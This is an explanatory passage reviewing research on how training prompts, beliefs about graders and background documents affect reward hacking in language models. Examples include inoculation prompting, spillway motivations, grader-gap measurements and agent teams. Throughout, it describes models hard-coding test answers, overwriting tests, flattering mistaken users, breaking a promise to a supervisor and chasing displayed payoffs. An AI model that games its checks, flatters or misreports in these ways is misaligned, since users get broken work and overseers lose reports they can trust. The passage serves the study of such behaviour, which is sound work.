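*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the state in reinforcement learning on language models as the prompt plus the text the model has written so far. A reward for hard-coding an answer therefore makes hard-coding more likely after that prompt. The effect on the model's behavior after other prompts depends on which parameters the update changed and what else those parameters affect.

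Suppose a toy model has two parameters. One, b, is its general tendency to hard-code answers. The other, c, counts only when a certain note appears in the prompt. The model hard-codes with probability 1/(1 + e^−(b + c)) when it sees the note and 1/(1 + e^−b) when it doesn't. Hard-coding scores 1 and everything else scores 0. Each update made with the note present raises b and c equally, and training stops when the model hard-codes 95% of the time. If b starts at −3, the results are:

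| Note in the training prompt | Starting value of c | Hard-coding at the start | Hard-coding after training, without the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5% | 95% |
| Unrelated to hard-coding | 0 | 5% | 49% |
| Encourages hard-coding | 3 | 50% | 18% |
| Strongly encourages it | 5 | 88% | 7% |

The reward rule is the same in every row. A note reduces the general habit because half of the change goes into c. An encouraging note reduces it further because the model already hard-codes often, so training has less to change.

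A description of the scorer could work in the same way. Suppose a model hard-codes half the time when told that a script will run one test, but only 5% of the time when told that an engineer will review its code. Developers train one copy with each description. If hard-coding fools both scorers, both copies reach 95% in training. When the developers remove the descriptions, the copy trained with the script description hard-codes 18% of the time and the other copy 49%. The second copy hard-coded less at first, so training had to change its general tendency more.

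### Asking for the cheat

In *inoculation prompting*, developers apply this idea deliberately by adding a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and removing it when they use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen 2 7B, on coding problems paired with solutions that hard-coded the answer to the one visible test. In some runs, each problem included a request for code that would pass that test and fail on other inputs.

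When the researchers later left out the request, these models cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same solutions with ordinary prompts. With two of the four requests they tried, the model did better than before training, although every training example was a cheat. The researchers think it still learned valid Python and how to follow instructions from those examples.

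In one prompt, which comes close to describing a feedback source, they told the model that it was "being judged based on whether your code makes the test below pass". A control prompt had the same opening but said the model was judged on whether its code was in Python 3. That control and three other unrelated instructions worked much worse than the requests to cheat. So the prompt had to match what the examples showed, not just mention a judge.

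As in the toy model, requests that made the original model misbehave more often were generally better at preventing it from learning the behaviour, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 across four experiments. But small changes in wording could matter a lot. In a test of flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was much more effective than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

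In a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the prompt makes the Spanish less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole during training.

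They also tested whether this depends on what the model has already learned. They taught a smaller model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these facts worked as inoculation after the model had learned them, but not before. Naming a feedback source may similarly affect training only if the model has already learned something about what that source rewards. The name of an unfamiliar engineer might have very little effect, while the model could have many associations with "a unit test".

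Both papers used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates fixed answers and receives no rewards. This makes the comparison cleaner in one respect, because the answers are the same with and without the request to cheat. In reinforcement learning, that request also changes which answers the model produces. *Recontextualization*, which Wichers and colleagues describe as concurrent work, adapts the method to reinforcement learning by generating answers with one prompt and training on them with another. For example, a model could answer an ordinary request, and training could then reinforce that answer as a response to a request to pass the test at any cost.

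Anthropic used inoculation in its study of production coding environments, described earlier, in which a model that learned to cheat also became misaligned in other ways. According to Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, even with inoculation the models became somewhat misaligned and cheated when Anthropic tested them.

Inoculated models can also still show the behaviour in other contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines GPT-4.1 models trained to write insecure code with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in their prompts. The inoculation reduced misalignment in standard tests, but it still appeared under several other system prompts, including a benign one. Tan and colleagues also found that prompts such as "You write insecure code" could bring out broad misalignment in inoculated models. A developer who tested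 such a model only with ordinary prompts could underestimate what it had learned.

### Describing the scorer

A prompt can describe the evaluator without giving the model permission to cheat. *Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training* proposes adding a description of the evaluator to every training prompt, then describing a better evaluator when the model is deployed.

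In one experiment, a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters judged users' answers to one-digit sums. A program played judges that were more or less susceptible to flattery. Each judge had a suggestibility score, s, between 0.5 and 1.5, which set the model's reward:

| User's answer | Model agrees | Model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | s | 1 |
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is higher | 0 |

Agreeing with a mistaken user therefore earns more reward than correcting them only when s is above 1. The prompt gave the judge's suggestibility as a percentage. A control model's prompts contained the same kind of percentages in random order, so the percentages carried no information about the judge.

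If the scores are spread evenly over the range, the control model earns an average of 1 by agreeing with a mistaken user, the same as it earns by correcting them. A model with accurate percentages can average 1.125 by agreeing only when s is above 1, so it has a reason to be honest with strict judges and flatter the others.

The researchers then told both models that the suggestibility was 0%, a value neither had seen in training. The model trained with accurate percentages agreed with wrong answers less often than the control. In another experiment, without rewards, models learned to write news articles from politically biased examples. When the researchers asked for articles that met an unbiased evaluator's standard, models trained with accurate labels showed 41.8% less bias than models trained with shuffled labels.

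The two arithmetic models faced the same reward rule, so the difference between them came from the accuracy of the description. But the rewards also varied from judge to judge, so the experiment can't show what the model would have learned if two descriptions had come with equal scores. In addition, every judge was a program.

An agent may also see the score itself. *Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) used reinforcement learning on models that could see their own payoff, such as a balance. The trained models chased the displayed payoff in new kinds of task, at the expense of the assigned task. Showing an agent a running score during training may therefore teach it something that the same scores would not teach if only the training process received them.

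### Opposite beliefs about the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing who the model thinks it is working for. In its opening example, a user asks a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should satisfy the grader and answers 4.

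Models may not treat claims in a prompt as true, so the researchers trained them on invented articles and textbooks to change their beliefs. One copy of a model learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority prefers ordinary for-loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law.

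The *grader gap* is the difference between the two copies in how often they write comprehensions. If the first copy writes them 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. Comparing two copies cancels out any general tendency to use comprehensions.

The researchers applied this to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. The gap stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the developer. In a separate check, training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat increased the grader gap from 33 to 86 points.

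The effect extended to honesty. In one task, the o3 model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish without it. Early in training, it made little difference whether the model had learned that graders reward honesty or that they reward finishing the task at all costs. Late in training, this strongly affected whether it kept its promise.

The two copies at each stage had the same reward history up to that point, so different beliefs about the grader were enough to make them behave differently. However, the documents changed the copies' beliefs about what the grader wanted, not about whether it was a person or a program. The researchers also changed these beliefs after reinforcement learning, so the result concerns how a trained model uses its beliefs, not what it would have learned had it held them from the start.

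### What a model has read about cheating

Developers can also change a model's beliefs before reinforcement learning. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues trained Anthropic models on two sets of invented documents. One set described Claude as often exploiting its rewards, and the other described it as never doing so. Neither set contained examples of how to cheat.

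| Model | Reward hacking before | After documents in which Claude cheats | After documents in which Claude never cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in the main series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The researchers then gave versions of Haiku the same simple reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the format of an answer. The version trained on text about a cheating Claude tried to overwrite a test function in 0.09% of coding tasks. The rate was 0.01% for the version trained on text about an honest Claude and 0.02% for a version trained on neither. These rates are tiny, but the format rewards gave none of the versions an incentive to overwrite tests.

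In a follow-up experiment, the researchers trained models in a simple environment that did encourage cheating. The models very rarely sought reward at first. All of them learned to cheat more, but those that had earlier read about a cheating Claude sought reward substantially more often after training than the others. This is the most direct evidence in this section suggesting that the same reward rule can produce different dispositions in models with different background knowledge. The researchers describe the whole study as preliminary.

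Unexpectedly, documents about the honest Claude also made the largest model reason about reward more often, in 2.2% of responses, up from 0.5%. Some of these documents explained that doing what users want is the best way to maximise reward, which still gave the model the idea of maximising it.

### A motive that developers can satisfy

In April 2026, Redwood Research proposed choosing in advance what a model will think it is doing when it cheats. Developers would give the model a mild desire to score well on the current task, by whatever criteria they describe. Redwood calls this desire a *spillway motivation*, after the channels that carry excess water safely past a dam. If flawed rewards then reinforce cheating, they may strengthen this desire instead of a more dangerous motivation.

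When the model is in use, developers tell it that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. A model that believes them has nothing to gain by cheating, so its other motives, which developers hope are good, should guide its behavior. In this proposal, what the developer tells the model defines the score, rather than a number in a file or an engineer's opinion. The model's desire for a high score should therefore respond more to that description than to the source behind the scoring.

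*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”*, published a few days later, tested this with Llama 3.3 70B. Each coding problem included one faulty test, so a correct solution earned no reward and hard-coding the expected answers earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on documents about an AI with a spillway motivation, and then on 200 worked examples of such an AI deciding to cheat. They told the model during reinforcement learning that its desire for score was unsatisfied, and told it at test time that the desire was satisfied.

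| Method | Cheating at test time |
|---|---|
| Spillway documents and worked examples | About 10% |
| Spillway documents without worked examples | About 100% |
| Best general request to cheat during training | About 50% |
| Request to hard-code the answers during training | About 0% |

All four methods used the same flawed tests, and therefore the same reward rule. But the models received different rewards over the course of training, because the preparation and prompts changed how often each model cheated at the start. The spillway model also had two rounds of extra training that the models asked to cheat did not, and the final test had only ten problems.

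The spillway result may have a simpler explanation. Whenever training rewarded cheating, the model had read that it was unsatisfied, so it may have learned to cheat after that wording without wanting a score. Researchers could check this by making small changes to the prompt that have nothing to do with satisfaction. If cheating fell just as much, wanting a score would explain little of the result.

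### Cheating without any training

Vaid's experiments with teams of agents show that context can greatly change agents' behavior without any training. The programming tasks included a faulty test, and according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), Vaid told the agents not to get around it and allowed them to report the problem. In one experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only legitimate work.

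The agents' parameters never changed, so the difference came from what they read, not from rewards. An agent that reads about an accepted cheat learns the trick and gets evidence about how the scorer would respond if the agent tried it.

Evidence about the scorer can't be the whole explanation, because rejecting improper solutions did little to stop later agents from cheating. After an AI reviewer had rejected almost every improper solution, 59 of 172 agents (34%) still cheated. A rejected solution still shows later agents how to cheat, and it may suggest that cheating is normal in that team.

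Results also varied by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. For *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved test hack in a code repository and ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on it 200 times. The agent never copied or removed the hack. Mawer thinks cheating spreads through the rules for accepting work, not through the code that agents find.

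Context like this could still affect later learning by changing what an agent tries. If two agents in training cheated at the rates in Vaid's experiment, the same scorer using the same rules would have more than 20 times as many cheats to reward from one agent as from the other.

### From permission to the source

Most of these researchers changed what a model believed about permission or about the scorer's wishes. Their comparisons differ in what they held constant:

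| Experiment | What the researchers changed | What they kept the same |
|---|---|---|
| Wichers and colleagues | Whether the prompt asked for the cheat | The answers the model learned from |
| Judges of one-digit sums | Whether the description of the judge was accurate | The reward rule |
| Højmark and colleagues | What the model believed the grader wanted | All earlier reinforcement learning |
| Hu and colleagues | What the model had read about Claude | The later reinforcement learning |
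| Vaid | What the agent saw of its teammates' work | The model's parameters |

These comparisons suggest that telling a model who scores it should affect what it learns if this changes what the model infers about what the scorer wants or whether cheating is allowed. None of them replaces a human scorer with a program.

Even when the rewards are the same, describing their source differently is likely to change how a model behaves. Telling a model that "an engineer will review your code" may lead it to write for a reader who cares about clarity and would resent a false report. "A script will run one test" suggests a narrower standard, and the model's training data probably includes many accounts of people gaming such tests. But much of this difference might disappear if both prompts specified that only passing the visible test mattered and that hard-coding was fine.

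Researchers could test this directly by training several copies of a model on the same answers and scores. The prompts would identify the scorer as an engineer for one copy, a script for another and an AI judge for a third. A fourth copy would see a meaningless code instead, to control for the effect of having any label. The researchers would then remove the labels and compare how often each copy cheated. Using the same answers matters because the labels could otherwise change which cheats each copy tried during training. However, at least some of the labels would be false, and a model that noticed might ignore them.

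### Whether the effects last

A description may lose its influence as training continues. In the toy model, suppose the developers use the note that encourages hard-coding and keep training until the model hard-codes 99.9% of the time instead of 95%. Its behaviour in training barely changes, but hard-coding without the note rises from 18% to 61%, because the rewards keep strengthening the model's general tendency to hard-code.

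There is some evidence of this in real models. In preliminary experiments on two of their tasks, Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation may work less well with more training steps. They suspect that training overrides the model's original understanding of the prompt. Redwood Research gives a related reason. If every training prompt recommends cheating, a model that ignores the recommendation and always cheats earns just as much reward. Redwood adds that Claude Opus 4.6 was probably trained with inoculation but still cheats on impossible tasks.

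Effects of background reading can fade too. When Hu and colleagues added more realistic training after their documents, attempts to overwrite tests fell to zero or nearly zero. Smaller effects on flattery and subtle reward hacking persisted after some kinds of training but not others.

Stronger models can respond more to what they have been told. Documents about a cheating Claude increased reasoning about reward more in larger models than in smaller ones, and o3 became more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader as training continued.

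These results may be consistent with each other if what matters is whether attending to the scorer earns reward. A model loses no reward by ignoring a description that never changes, but it does lose reward if the description changes along with the scoring. Even then, a model may settle into ignoring it. When researchers trained the judge of one-digit sums, they had to encourage extra exploration to prevent this. Redwood Research suggests occasionally changing the reward and telling the model, so that it has to consider how it is being scored.

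In the two rooms, each copy of the coding agent reads about only one scorer, so long training could gradually remove the description's effect and leave both copies with similar habits. But if one agent works in both rooms, and different cheats work on the engineer and the script, the agent gets the most reward by finding out which of them is scoring and choosing its cheat accordingly. More training should then make its behavior depend more on the source.
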